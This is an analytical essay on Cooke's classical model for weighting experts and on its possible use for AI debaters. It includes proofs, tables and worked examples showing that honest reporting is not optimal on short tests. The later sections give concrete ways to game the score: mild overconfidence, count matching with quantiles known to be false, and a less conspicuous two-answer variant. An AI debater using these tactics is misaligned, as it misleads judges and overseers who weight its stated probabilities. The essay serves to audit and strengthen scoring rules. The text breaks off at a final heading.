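# Gaming performance-based weights: how experts and AI debaters can exploit a calibration score, and which scoring rules resist

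## How experts are scored and weighted, and why AI debaters might be

Structured expert judgment is a way of getting probabilities from experts when data are too scarce to settle a question. Researchers have used it to estimate how far melting ice sheets will raise sea levels and how dangerous particular volcanoes are. Experts seldom agree, so the analyst needs a rule for combining their answers. The obvious rule is to average everyone equally. In the classical model, published by the mathematician Roger Cooke in 1991, the analyst instead tests the experts on questions with known answers and gives more weight to those whose probabilities better fit those answers.

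An expert with more weight has more influence on the study's result. Experts who care about that result, or who only want to look good, have a reason to try to raise their scores. Whether stating their real beliefs is the best way to do that depends on how the scores and weights are calculated.

### Counting where the true values fall

The analyst writes two sets of questions. Target questions are the ones the study is about, and their answers usually come too late to score anyone. The analyst instead scores the experts on seed questions, which come from the same field or a nearby one. In an example from Hanea and Nane's *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (2021), experts in November 2019 estimate the share of European children who went unvaccinated in 2015–2018, which the World Health Organization will publish that December. The target question is the same share in 2030. Hanea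 and Nane rank predictions like this one as the best seed questions, and already recorded values from an adjacent field as the last resort. The experts should not be able to recall the answer, because recalling it would show little about how they handle uncertainty.

For every question, seed or target, the expert states three quantiles. Suppose she gives a 5% quantile of 4, a 50% quantile of 7 and a 95% quantile of 12. This means she thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is 4 or less, a 50% chance that it is 7 or less, and a 5% chance that it is above 12. Her three numbers divide the scale into four intervals with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The format fixes these probabilities, and she chooses only the boundaries.

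When the true values of the N seed questions are in, the analyst works out what share of them fell in each of her intervals. Call these shares s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄). Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, compares them with the expected shares through the statistic

2N · I(s | p) = 2N · [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

An empty interval adds zero. The quantity I(s | p), which statisticians call relative information or Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the observed shares equal the expected ones and grows as they differ more. Under the hypothesis that each true value lands in one of the expert's intervals independently, at the stated rates, the statistic follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom when N is large. The calibration score is the p-value of this hypothesis, which is the probability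 of a mismatch at least as large as the observed one if the hypothesis were true. A score near 1 means a good fit. Cooke stresses that the p-value only measures how well the data support the experts' probabilities and is not a means of "rejecting" experts.

With ten seed questions an expert should expect half a true value below her 5% quantile, four and a half in each middle interval, and half a true value above her 95% quantile. Some possible results:

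| True values in the four intervals | Statistic | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.11 | 0.55 |
| 1, 6, 2, 1 | 2.98 | 0.39 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6.22 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.01 | 0.0018 |

The expert in the bottom row is overconfident, since six of ten true values fell outside ranges that should have contained 90% of them. Each of the two outer intervals contributes 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05), about 0.54, and each of the two middle intervals contributes 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45), about −0.16. The four terms sum to 0.75, and multiplying by 2N = 20 gives 15.0. A chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 15.0 with probability of about 0.002.

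No one can do better than the top row with ten questions, because half a true value cannot fall in an interval. A perfect score of 1 requires at least twenty questions.

The row with 0.39 comes from Hanea and Nane's comparison of two experts whose answers to ten questions differed only in four medians. The lower-scoring expert's four medians were exactly right. A true value that equals the median counts in the interval below it, so the exact hits made her counts lopsided, and she scored 0.39 while the other expert scored 0.83. Hanea and Nane conclude that both experts are well calibrated and that an analyst should not give much importance to the gap. That advice is sensible, but the weights use the raw scores, so at equal information one expert would still get about twice the weight of the other.

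Ten seed questions are few for this test. In Hanea and Nane's simulations, the true distribution of the statistic at N = 10 was far from chi-square, and they recommend at least 15 seed questions for a study with up to 35 target questions. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, acknowledges that ten observations can reveal only gross differences between experts. He defends ten as a compromise that limits the burden on experts, and says that gross differences usually exist.

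The hypothesis also treats the seed questions as independent, but they often concern the same indicator in several regions or years. If one anomaly moved all of those values, they land on the same side of everyone's quantiles, and a good expert looks bad. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated panels of this kind and found that the usual test, at a nominal 5% level, rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts. In three real social-science studies, he estimated that 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, though his conclusions about individual experts change with how one models the dependence.

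Cooke holds that independence is something the client wants from an expert, who should not need to learn from the early answers to do well on the later ones. Calleo's reply seems right where the questions share a cause, because even an ideal reasoner with exactly correct uncertainty about each quantity would make dependent errors. Test designers should therefore spread the seed questions over unrelated causes, and auditors should look for clusters of questions that share one.

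### From the score to a weight

An expert could get good calibration by giving very wide ranges, which would be of little use to anybody. The classical model therefore has a second measure, the information score. For each question the analyst fixes a background distribution, usually uniform over a range that covers all the experts' quantiles and the true value, plus 10% on either side. The expert's own distribution spreads her stated probability evenly within each interval. Her information on that question is

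p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

where rₖ is the fraction of the background range that her k-th interval covers. The information score is the average over the questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, Hanea and Nane give 0.55 for the quantiles 30, 50, 70 and 1.14 for the tighter set 40, 50, 60. They also give 1.15 for the lopsided set 15, 17, 75, because it packs 45% of the probability into two points of the scale, so the score is not simply a measure of width.

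The true value affects an expert's information score only through the background range, so she can raise the score at will by moving her quantiles closer together. Her score also depends on her colleagues' answers, because the range covers everyone's answers.

The weight of expert e multiplies the two scores and applies a cut-off α:

w(e) = calibration(e) × information(e) if calibration(e) ≥ α, and 0 otherwise.

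Suppose the overconfident expert from the table has an information score of 1.14. Her weight before normalisation is 0.0018 × 1.14, or about 0.002. A colleague with counts of 1, 4, 4, 1 and ranges twice as wide has a weight of 0.83 × 0.55, or about 0.46. In a panel of two, the overconfident expert gets less than half a percent of the total weight, and with a cut-off of 0.05 she gets none. To match her colleague's weight, she would need an information score several hundred times her colleague's. Among 322 experts in studies from before 2006, Hanea and Nane found information scores between 0.25 and 3.81.

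Calibration dominates because the calibration score varies much more than the information score. Information is an average of logarithms, and halving all of one's ranges roughly doubles it. The calibration score is a tail probability, which shrinks almost exponentially as the statistic grows, and the statistic is proportional to N. Going from 1, 4, 4, 1 to 2, 3, 3, 2 divides the score by about eight, and going from there to 3, 2, 2, 3 divides it by more than fifty. Cooke reports that information scores within a panel typically differ by a factor of less than three, while calibration scores differ by orders of magnitude. He intended this, because if information counted for more, an expert could make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges.

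The analyst then builds a linear pool. For each question the pooled density is the weighted average of the experts' densities:

f(x) = Σ w(e) · fₑ(x) / Σ w(e)

Cooke calls this pooled distribution the "decision maker". It has quantiles, so the analyst can score it on the seed questions as if it were another expert. One way to choose the cut-off α is therefore to try each expert's calibration score and keep the value that maximises the pool's own calibration times information. According to Cooke, this usually leaves only one or two experts with any weight. Analysts who find that too harsh set α at 0.05 or 0.01, or low enough to include every expert.

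Cooke requires the weight itself to be a scoring rule that favours honesty. He had tried searching directly for the weights that give the best-scoring pool, but on real data those weights bore little relation to how well each expert had done. He also did not want to encourage experts to tilt their answers towards an outcome they liked.

A variant called "item weights" uses the information score on each question instead of the average. Experts can then lower their own influence where they know little, but they can also narrow their quantiles on a target question that no one will check and so raise their influence on it.

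### What it means for a score to favour honesty

The standard term is "strictly proper". A scoring rule is strictly proper if an expert gets the best expected score by stating her true belief, and by stating nothing else. The Brier score, familiar from weather forecasting, is the usual example. Someone who believes that rain has probability q, and who says r, pays (1 − r)² if it rains and r² if it does not, and her expected penalty is

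q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest at r = q and nowhere else. (Some versions of the score double this number, which changes nothing.) It is easy to write down a rule without this property. Replace the squares with plain distances, so that she pays 1 − r or r, and a forecaster who believes 60% does best to say 100%.

Cooke claims a weaker property for the classical model's weight, *asymptotic* strict propriety. It holds in the long run and concerns the expert's average probabilities over a whole set of questions. The weight includes the cut-off because the proof requires it.

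### How analysts have used it

*Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) uses a database of 49 studies, with 526 experts, 580 seed questions and 6,761 individual forecasts with known outcomes. Each expert answered between 7 and 21 seed questions, and the most common number was ten, in 21 of the 49 studies. The test in the worked example above is therefore about as long as those used to set real weights.

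Most experts are poorly calibrated. Of the 322 experts in the pre-2006 studies, 73% had a calibration score below 0.05. Nane and Cooke's newer data show the same pattern, with true values falling too often in the tails of the experts' distributions.

Pools of experts do better than individual experts. Cooke's 2022 supplement extends the database to 58 studies. The performance-weighted pool had a higher calibration score than the equal-weight pool in 45 of them, and a higher product of calibration and information in 53. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, the calibration score was 0.13 with equal weights and 0.94 with performance weights. These comparisons favor performance weighting because the same seed questions were used to set the weights and to score the result, though Cooke also reports an advantage on held-out seed questions. Weighting also cannot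 make up for a bad panel. In a study of five experts that the supplement lists as "Spain", the equal-weight pool had a calibration score of 0.00001, and performance weights raised it only to 0.00004.

### Why anyone would weight AI debaters

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a human or AI judge decides between them. Debate is meant to let a judge who could not work out the answer alone still recognize which argument withstands criticism. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports some evidence that this works with human judges. The Brier score of judges who watched a debate improved from 0.272 to 0.231 (lower is better), while that of judges who heard from a single AI consultant worsened from 0.266 to 0.335.

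A debater's job, however, is to win. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) treats debate as a game in which each side wants the judge to pick it, so the judge's rule determines how both sides behave. The usual performance measures are also based on winning. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) rates debaters by how often the judge chose their side and by Elo ratings, as in chess. A high rating shows that a debater is persuasive but doesn't measure whether its numbers are right.

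Suppose two AI debaters argue over whether a city should lower its speed limit. The dispute is partly about facts (how many deaths the change would prevent and how much longer journeys would take) and partly about values (how much delay a saved life is worth). The judge may want to decide the value question herself, or leave it to the city's voters, but still need help with the facts. She could ask each debater to assign probabilities to its factual claims, then weight them by how well that debater's earlier probabilities scored on claims that have since been checked. This would reduce how much a debater's eloquence affects her view of the facts.

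There are reasons not to take a debater's stated confidence at face value. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), two opposing language models each expect to win, and they cannot both be right. The same study tried a jury of AI judges but did not use it for its main findings, partly because only 38.3% of the decisions were unanimous. Judges also often have nothing to check the facts against. In one setup in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), an AI judge has to decide from an assigned prior belief and the transcript, without outside knowledge.

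Some would object to weighting debaters by their track records. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) describes an adjudicator that scores logic and ethics separately, which is similar to separating facts from values. The design hides the debaters' personas from the adjudicator so that the verdict depends on the argument and not on who made it. Track-record weights would make the verdict depend partly on who is arguing. That is easier to defend when a debater gives only a probability, because the judge cannot inspect a bare probability for flaws as she can an argument.

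Researchers have begun to borrow from the classical model for language models, though not for debaters. The closest work is Zheng and Zhang (2026). *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* used a fifth of the questions in two multiple-choice benchmarks as seed questions, weighted each model by its score in the relevant subject, and pooled the models' probabilities on the rest. On the harder benchmark, this raised the accuracy of a panel of seven models of uneven quality from 83.8% under equal weights to 87.8%. The best single model reached 88.0%, but it was wrong with more than 70% confidence on 3.3% of questions, against 1.8% for the weighted pool. The gain was much larger in a panel of three real models and five synthetic experts that were confidently wrong about economics. Accuracy in that subject was 88.9% with performance-based weights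 and 67.4% with equal weights.

Zheng and Zhang call this "Cooke weighting", but it shares only the seed questions and the linear pool with Cooke's method. A model's weight grows exponentially with the average log probability it gave to the correct answer. The method uses no quantiles, calibration p-value or cut-off. Their bad experts followed fixed scripts, so the experiment does not test what happens when an expert adapts to the score.

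In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) had panels of five language-model personas repeat a well-known study of ice sheets. They collected 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, as in the original study, but weighted the answers equally instead of by performance. For 2050 under strong warming, the models' medians were about 65 millimetres of sea-level rise, roughly half the human experts' 120. In separate tests on cybersecurity benchmarks, the ranges that the models called plausible contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating those ranges as calibrated intervals.

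Unequal weights for language models also appear outside this tradition. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) combines pairs of models in weighted linear pools and scores the pools by Brier score. In one group, the best pair scored 0.102 and the benchmark model 0.109, a difference within the margin of error. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports on an AI risk workshop where some participants worried that language models lack empirical validation as stand-in experts. There was also strong interest in finding out whether they could do the job.

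No published study appears to have used the classical model to score AI debaters' stated probabilities, or to have weighted the debaters by those scores. For now, arguments for or against this proposal have to rely on evidence from human panels and the theory of scoring rules.

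## What the honesty guarantee of the calibration score covers

Cooke imposed an honesty requirement on his weights partly to discourage "gaming" the system. In *Building on Foundations* (2021), an interview, he lists neutrality among the conditions for using experts scientifically and equates neutrality with proper scoring rules.

His mathematical support is a theorem and two propositions, which he published in 1991 and simplified in 2016. In his summary, an expert maximises her long-run expected score if, and only if, her stated probabilities match her true beliefs. He proves a narrower claim, and an expert who wants to game the score can look for ways to do so in the cases his proof does not cover.

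### Honesty about an average

Most scoring rules grade one answer at a time, so they can miss a pattern across answers. Nane and Cooke give the example of an expert who assigns heads a probability of ½ on each of 100 coin tosses. The Brier score penalizes her equally for heads and tails, so she gets the same score for 100 heads in a row as for 50 heads and 50 tails. Yet 100 heads would be overwhelming evidence that she was wrong about the coin. Only a rule that compares the overall share of heads with her stated probability can detect the error.

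An average-probability rule makes that comparison. Its two inputs are the probabilities p = (p₁, …, pₘ) that the expert states for the m possible outcomes and the shares s = (s₁, …, sₘ) of the N questions in which each outcome occurred. She may think an outcome likely on one question and unlikely on the next, but the rule concerns only the average of her beliefs. Let qᵢ be the average probability she privately gives outcome i over the N questions. Cooke calls a rule strictly proper for average probabilities if, whatever her beliefs, p = q is the only statement that gives her the best expected score.

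The average of an expert's probabilities is a workable target because it equals the share of yeses she expects. Her expected number of yeses among ten questions is the sum of her ten probabilities, even if she thinks the questions are connected. If she gives five events a 90% chance and five others a 10% chance, she expects five to happen, and the rule rewards her for stating 50%.

Cooke's Theorem 9.1 describes which rules can have this property. Take a rule R(p, s) that is differentiable in p. The expert's expected score is flat at p = q, for every belief she might hold, exactly when the slopes of R have the form

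∂R/∂pᵢ = gᵢ · (pᵢ − sᵢ) + Σ gᵢⱼₖ · (sⱼpₖ − sₖpⱼ)

where the sum runs over pairs of outcomes k < j, and the g's may depend on p and N but not on s. It is easy to see that such slopes are enough. Since the g's do not involve s, taking her expectation just replaces each sᵢ with qᵢ, and every bracket is then zero at p = q. To show that no other slopes will do, Cooke counts dimensions: slopes of this form already span everything compatible with flatness. A flat point need not be the best point, so one still has to check each candidate rule.

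Relative information, the I(s | p) inside the calibration statistic, makes honesty about the average optimal when used as a penalty. The expert's expected value of I(s | p) is a term that does not depend on p, minus Σ qᵢ ln pᵢ. This expected value is smallest only at p = q. Honesty is therefore optimal for any number of questions, even one, and for any beliefs about how the questions are connected.

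Small changes to the measure can destroy this property. Cooke notes that the textbook chi-square measure, Σ (sᵢ − pᵢ)²/pᵢ, lacks it, although the two measures are nearly proportional when the fit is good. Dividing by pᵢ heavily penalises experts when something they called unlikely happens. An expert who believes that each of ten independent questions has a 90% chance of yes would minimise her expected chi-square penalty by stating about 87%. With a single question, she would state 75%.

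The classical model, however, converts the statistic into a p-value instead of using relative information as the penalty, which breaks the exact guarantee. The slope of the p-value contains the chi-square density at the observed statistic, which depends on s in a way that Theorem 9.1 does not allow. Cooke accepts this because he wants a weight that is familiar and easy to explain, and in which calibration dominates information. Nane and Cooke add that rules that are proper only in the limit allow the calibration and information scores to be multiplied.

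### The weaker, long-run version

Cooke defines two long-run versions of the property. In the strong version, the statement that maximises the expert's expected score approaches her true average as the number of questions N grows. In the weak version, for every false statement r, there is some number of questions beyond which stating the true average has a higher expected score than stating r. Cooke proves the weak version for the calibration score.

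The weak version allows the number of questions to differ for each false statement, so however many questions there are, some false statement close to the truth might still beat honesty. Cooke's summary, with its "if, and only if", therefore goes further than his proof.

The proof also needs adapting before it applies to quantiles. In Cooke's theory, the outcomes are fixed and the expert chooses their probabilities. With quantiles, the probabilities are fixed and the expert chooses the intervals. The outcome of a question is the interval in which the true value lands. The expert is honest on average if she believes that, over the whole set of questions, 5% of the true values will land below her 5% quantiles, 45% between her 5% and 50% quantiles, and so on.

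### Why a false average eventually fails

Proposition 9.4 deals with a pass-or-fail score. The expert gets 1 if the statistic 2N · I(s | p) is at most some threshold t, and 0 otherwise. Cooke assumes that the expert regards the questions as independent draws from one distribution q.

If she states q, then for large N the statistic follows the chi-square distribution, with distribution function F, so she passes with probability F(t). With four intervals and a threshold of t = 7.81, this probability is 95%, which corresponds to a cut-off of 0.05.

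Suppose she states some other r. Given her belief q, she expects the observed shares s to converge to q, by the law of large numbers. The mismatch I(s | r) then converges to I(q | r), a fixed positive number. The statistic is 2N times the mismatch, so it eventually passes any fixed threshold as questions are added. Cooke uses Egoroff's theorem to show that for any small probability d, there is a number of questions N beyond which she fails with probability greater than 1 − d. Choosing d below F(t) makes her expected score from r less than her expected score from honesty, which completes the proof.

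Proposition 9.5 concerns the calibration score itself, with zero for anyone who fails. A false average still earns nothing in the limit, because the calibration score is never higher than the pass-or-fail score. An honest expert's limit takes more work. Writing X for the statistic, her score is 1 − F(X) when she passes. Her expected score is therefore the probability of passing, which tends to F(t), minus the contribution of F(X) from the cases in which she passes. When X follows the distribution F, the quantity F(X) is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so this contribution tends to the integral of u from 0 to F(t), or F(t)²/2. The limit is

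F(t) − F(t)²/2.

With a cut-off of 0.05, F(t) is 0.95 and the limit is 0.499. The limit is one half with a very low cut-off and 0.375 with an unusually harsh cut-off of 0.5.

So an honest expert whose beliefs are right can expect a calibration score of only about one half, and her score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. This matters to anyone who reads the weights as a ranking of skill. Suppose two such experts answer many questions, and their scores are independent. Leaving the cut-off aside, one will score at least twice as high as the other in half of all studies, and at least ten times as high in one in ten.

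The limit also shows how gaming could raise the score. An honest expert's counts vary randomly around their expected values, which keeps the expert's average score near one half, although the maximum is 1. An expert who can make the counts vary less can expect a higher score than an honest one.

### What the cut-off contributes

Cooke (2008) acknowledged in *Response to discussants* that the theory requires a positive cut-off but does not determine how high it should be. The volcanologist Willy Aspinall sets it low enough to keep every expert. Cooke calls this "not really consistent with the scoring rule philosophy", but adds that it has worked well.

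The proofs assume a finite threshold but do not show that one is necessary. The calibration score alone favors honesty in the long run with or without a threshold, because a false average drives the p-value to zero while an honest average still scores about one half.

The cut-off has a clearer purpose once the weight includes information. With ten questions, the lowest possible calibration score is about 6 × 10⁻¹³, which is still positive, and the information score has no upper limit. Without a cut-off, an expert who gave extremely narrow ranges could in theory have a larger product of the two scores than any honest colleague, whatever the true values were. No one could write down quantiles close enough together to do this, so the practical case against Aspinall's choice is weak. An auditor who finds a study with no cut-off should record that Cooke's proof does not apply as written, but should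 worry more about the other conditions.

### How long the long run is

The guarantee covers no fixed number of questions, and the studies in Nane and Cooke's database stop at 21. Some idea of the distance comes from asking how many questions it takes for the mismatch alone to push the statistic to 7.81. Suppose an expert narrows her ranges to look more informed, and privately believes that more than 5% of the true values will land beyond each of her outer quantiles:

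| Share she really expects beyond each outer quantile | Mismatch I(q \| p) | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.75 | 6 |
| 10% | 0.044 | 88 |
| 6% | 0.0021 | about 1,860 |

Chance variation adds about three to the statistic on average, so many experts would fail somewhat earlier. Even so, no study in the database was long enough to reliably expose the expert in the middle row, who expects to miss twice as often as she admits. A grossly overconfident expert loses weight within a study of normal length. The theorem does not protect against milder exaggeration at that length, so one has to calculate directly whether honesty is the better strategy with ten or twenty questions.

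### Honest on average, dishonest on each question

Suppose that on half the questions the expert raises her 5% quantile until she sees a 10% chance that the true value lies below it. On the other half, she lowers it until she sees almost no chance. The chance still averages 5% across all the questions, so the share of true values below her quantiles will approach 5% in the long run, as she stated. The long-run argument therefore doesn't show that she would be penalized, even though every quantile misstates her beliefs.

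Taken further, this becomes count matching, in which the expert places her quantiles so that the expected number of true values in each interval is right, whatever she believes about each question. Count matching also makes the counts vary less. If she is sure that one particular value out of twenty will fall below her 5% quantile and the other nineteen will not, she can be sure of a count of one in that interval. An honest expert also expects one, but may get none or three.

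Cooke's comparison leaves out such strategies because it requires the questions to be alike. An honest expert who treats the questions as independent automatically meets this condition, since each true value has the same 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% chances of landing in her intervals. An expert who shifts her quantiles differently from question to question does not. The propositions show that honesty beats statements that are equally false on every question, but they do not cover mixtures whose errors cancel.

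Nane and Cooke state the guarantee more broadly, for "all product measures", which taken literally includes independent questions with different probabilities. The law of large numbers would still expose a false average, but the limit of about one half for honest experts would no longer be a limit for everyone. Once two sets of quantiles both have the right average, the choice between them can depend on the information score, and the more informative set need not be the honest one.

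### When the expert sees a common cause

The proofs also require the expert to regard the questions as independent. If she has good reason to think they share a cause, honest quantiles can stop being her best answer.

In an extreme case, an expert estimates vaccination rates in ten regions, and a single national event will move all ten by the same amount. She does not know the event's size or direction, so her honest quantiles leave room on both sides. If the event turns out to be at the 70th percentile of what she thought possible, all ten true values land between her 50% and 95% quantiles, and her calibration score is about 0.001. With twenty regions it would be less than one in a million. Before she answers, she can foresee that the values will all land on the same side and give her a low score, but not which side.

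She could protect herself by setting her medians too high in five regions and too low in the other five, while keeping her outer quantiles wide. Half of the true values would then land on each side of her medians however the event turned out, and counts of 0, 5, 5, 0 would give her a score of 0.55. Her average probabilities are right in both cases. Dependence between seed questions is therefore unfair to good experts and also gives them a reason to misreport.

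More questions of the same kind do not help. Calleo shows that when every pair of questions has some minimum correlation, the observed shares need not converge to the stated probabilities, even for a perfectly calibrated expert. The statistic then grows for honest experts too. In his model, with a minimum correlation of 0.25, no number of seed questions can carry more information than about 15 independent ones, so a guarantee that holds only in the long run is of little use.

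### The bounds on information

Proposition 9.5 allows the analyst to multiply the calibration score by another factor, provided that the factor always stays between two fixed positive numbers *a* and *b*. This works because a false average receives at most *b* times a quantity that goes to zero, while an honest one receives at least *a* times a quantity close to one half.

The actual information score has no such upper bound. If an expert moves all three quantiles on a question ten times closer together, her information on that question rises by about 0.9 × ln 10, or 2.1, and she can repeat this as often as she likes. On a test of ten questions, doing it once on one question adds about 0.2 to her average. She risks little if she expects the true value to fall in an interval where one more true value would barely lower her calibration score.

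Cooke's factor also differs from the score that analysts use. In the proposition, the factor depends only on the stated probabilities and the number of questions, whereas the analysts' score depends on the expert's boundaries and the background range. This difference doesn't affect the result as long as the bounds on the factor hold, because the proof uses no other property of the factor.

An analyst can enforce the bounds by setting a minimum and a maximum for the information score. This would seldom affect human experts, because limits of 0.25 and 4 would include everyone in Hanea and Nane's data. But the limits only restore the long-run result. Within them, a dishonest expert could still have an information score sixteen times that of an honest one, and the honest expert would get more weight only if their calibration score was more than sixteen times the dishonest expert's.

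### Clemen's question

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the weighting scheme gives experts a positive incentive to report their beliefs honestly for each variable. Cooke's own proofs imply that it does not. Calleo lists Clemen among the critics who have pointed out that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule.

Cooke did not claim otherwise in his reply. He wrote that he had nothing to add to his book on the theory, and that rewarding individual answers is a quite different goal from obtaining accurate and informative combinations. He illustrated this with two hypothetical rain forecasters. A rule that grades single forecasts gives the better score to the one whose frequencies are badly wrong. He considered Clemen's other question, about performance outside the seed set, more important.

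The reply reasonably defends what Cooke chose to optimise. People who commission a study want a pooled distribution whose stated probabilities match observed frequencies, and a rule that scores single answers can favour an expert who would make the pool less well calibrated. But the analyst builds the pool for each target question from the experts' answers to that question. If an expert's errors cancel only across a whole set of questions, the pool for any one question still contains her full error. Clemen's worry therefore applies to the study's results as well as to the seed questions.

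Cooke has since addressed gaming directly in *Building on Foundations*, where he calls it theoretically possible but says it "would be easy to spot". In all the applications he knew of, he and his colleagues had suspected only one expert of letting business interests influence his answers. This is some evidence that gaming has been rare among human experts, who often have little to gain from it, but weaker evidence that gaming is easy to detect, because analysts can only count the cases they noticed. Anyone who read the answers would notice quantiles that are absurdly narrow or far from everyone else's, but not modest shifts whose errors cancel, which could leave an expert with better-looking counts than her honest colleagues.

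## Testing the calibration score against an expert who games it

Cooke's theorem does not settle whether honesty gives the better score on a test of ten or twenty questions, but we can check by calculating the score for each strategy. The figures below follow from the definitions of the two scores, unless a source is cited. They assume independent questions, a perfectly calibrated honest expert, and no cut-off.

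With ten questions, the honest expert can expect a calibration score of about 0.44, slightly less than her long-run average of 0.5. This figure is the average score over all possible sets of counts, weighted by their probabilities. Her score varies a lot by luck, with a standard deviation of about 0.21. If the analyst set a cut-off at 0.05, the honest expert would lose all her weight in about 3% of ten-question tests.

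### Shading every answer alike

The simplest way to cheat is to make every range a little wider or narrower than the expert believes it should be. If a miss is a true value outside the range from the 5% to the 95% quantile, an honest expert expects to miss 10% of the time.

| Share of misses she really expects | Expected calibration score, ten questions |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.41 |
| 7% | 0.45 |
| 10% (honest) | 0.44 |
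| 20% | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.24 |

Widening the ranges until 7% of true values fall outside is about the best she can do. Tests with exactly one miss average a score of 0.53, compared with 0.41 for no misses, 0.42 for two and 0.19 for three. Slightly wider ranges make three misses less likely, but they also make it more likely that she has none.

Her calibration score gains less than 2%. If her beliefs follow a bell curve, she has to widen her ranges by about 10% to get that gain, which lowers her information score by about 0.09. Hanea and Nane report that half of their 322 experts had information scores above 1.47. For an expert with a score of 1.47, a drop of 0.09 is about 6%, which is more than the gain in calibration, so the product of the two scores falls.

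Mild overconfidence scores slightly better than honesty. Suppose an expert's honest quantiles are 30, 50 and 70 on every question, on a scale from 0 to 100. If she states 34, 50 and 66 instead, she expects to miss 19% of the time. Her expected calibration score drops from 0.44 to 0.37, but her information score rises from 0.55 to 0.74, so the product of the two goes up by about 13%. No other amount of narrowing does much better, and if she narrows until she expects to miss 30% of the time, the product falls below her honest score.

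Experts who know more gain less by shading their answers. Someone whose honest quantiles are 43, 50 and 57 can add only about 1% to her product, because narrowing all ranges by a given percentage adds about the same amount to anyone's information score, and hers is already high. So on a ten-question test, honest answers don't quite maximize an expert's product, but she gains little by shading them all the same way.

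### Fixing the counts in advance

Count matching raises the score much more. On ten questions, the best counts are 1, 4, 4, 1. An expert who can set her quantiles to guarantee these counts scores 0.83 every time, nearly twice an honest expert's average.

Adding questions does not remove this advantage. With fifteen questions, the best score is 0.97. With twenty, counts of 1, 9, 9, 1 match the stated probabilities exactly and give 1.00. Beyond twenty, the best score stays close to 1, while an honest expert's average score never rises above about one half. The honesty theorem does not rule this out, because it compares only strategies that treat every question alike.

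It might seem that she would have to know a lot to control where the true values land, but she needs to know almost nothing. Suppose all ten answers are fractions between 0 and 1, and all she knows is that each lies somewhere between 0.03 and 0.97. She can answer as follows:

| Number of questions | Her 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles | Where the true value must fall | Information per question |
|---|---|---|---|
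| 4 | 0.02, 0.97, 0.98 | between the 5% and 50% quantiles | 1.47 |
| 4 | 0.02, 0.03, 0.98 | between the 50% and 95% quantiles | 1.47 |
| 1 | 0.005, 0.01, 0.015 | above the 95% quantile | 4.02 |
| 1 | 0.985, 0.99, 0.995 | below the 5% quantile | 4.02 |

The counts are 1, 4, 4, 1 whatever the true values turn out to be.

She also gets a high information score. In the first row, she puts 45% of her probability between 0.97 and 0.98, although she knows the true value is not there. That band covers 1% of the scale, so it contributes 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.01), or 1.71, to her information score on the question. The wide interval that is sure to contain the true value subtracts only 0.34. Her information score averages 1.98 over the ten questions.

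An honest expert who knows just as little might state 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 each time. Her information score is 0.23, and her expected product of calibration and information is 0.44 × 0.23, or about 0.10. The count matcher's product is 0.83 × 1.98, or about 1.64, 16 times as high. If the honest expert happened to get perfect counts too, the count matcher would still have almost nine times her weight.

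Even a perfectly calibrated expert with an information score of 1.47 has an expected product of 0.65, so someone who knows nothing about the subject can expect about two and a half times her weight by gaming the score.

These figures assume that the analyst fixes the background range at 0 to 1. Hanea and Nane call this a safe choice for percentages. However, the standard software, Excalibur, does not allow it and builds the range from the experts' answers. Under Excalibur's rule, with one honest colleague who states 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the count matcher's expected product is eleven or twelve times her colleague's.

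The usual way of choosing the cut-off could make matters worse. An analyst who tries each expert's calibration score as a cut-off will also try the count matcher's 0.83, which removes everyone without perfect counts. If nobody else has perfect counts, the pool consists of the count matcher's distributions alone and has a product of 1.64. Cooke lists this product for the performance-weighted pools of 21 real studies, and only one was higher, at 2.11. The comparison is rough because the studies had different numbers of questions and different ranges, but 1.64 would be hard for a pool of honest experts to beat.

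Limiting the information score would not help either, because the count matcher's average of 1.98 is well within the range of ordinary experts.

A more promising change is to stop rewarding small differences in calibration, which Hanea and Nane consider unimportant. Everyone above a threshold such as 0.05 would get the same calibration score. Honest experts pass about 97% of the time, so the count matcher's advantage in calibration would almost vanish. But the information score would then decide the weights among those who pass, and she would still have about nine times the weight of her honest colleague, so the change only works with an information measure that she cannot raise so easily.

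### A less conspicuous version

She can game the score by distorting only two of her ten medians. Suppose she states 0.02, 0.5 and 0.98 on eight questions, where 0.5 is her honest median, and gives the two extreme answers from the table on the other two. She is then sure of one miss on each side, and only the split around her eight honest medians depends on luck. Her expected calibration score is 0.63.

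Her average information score is 0.83, and 0.80 of that comes from the two answers she knows are wrong. The product is about 0.52, five times the honest expert's. A reader who looked at the eight wide ranges would think she was cautious.

### An expert who already knows the answers

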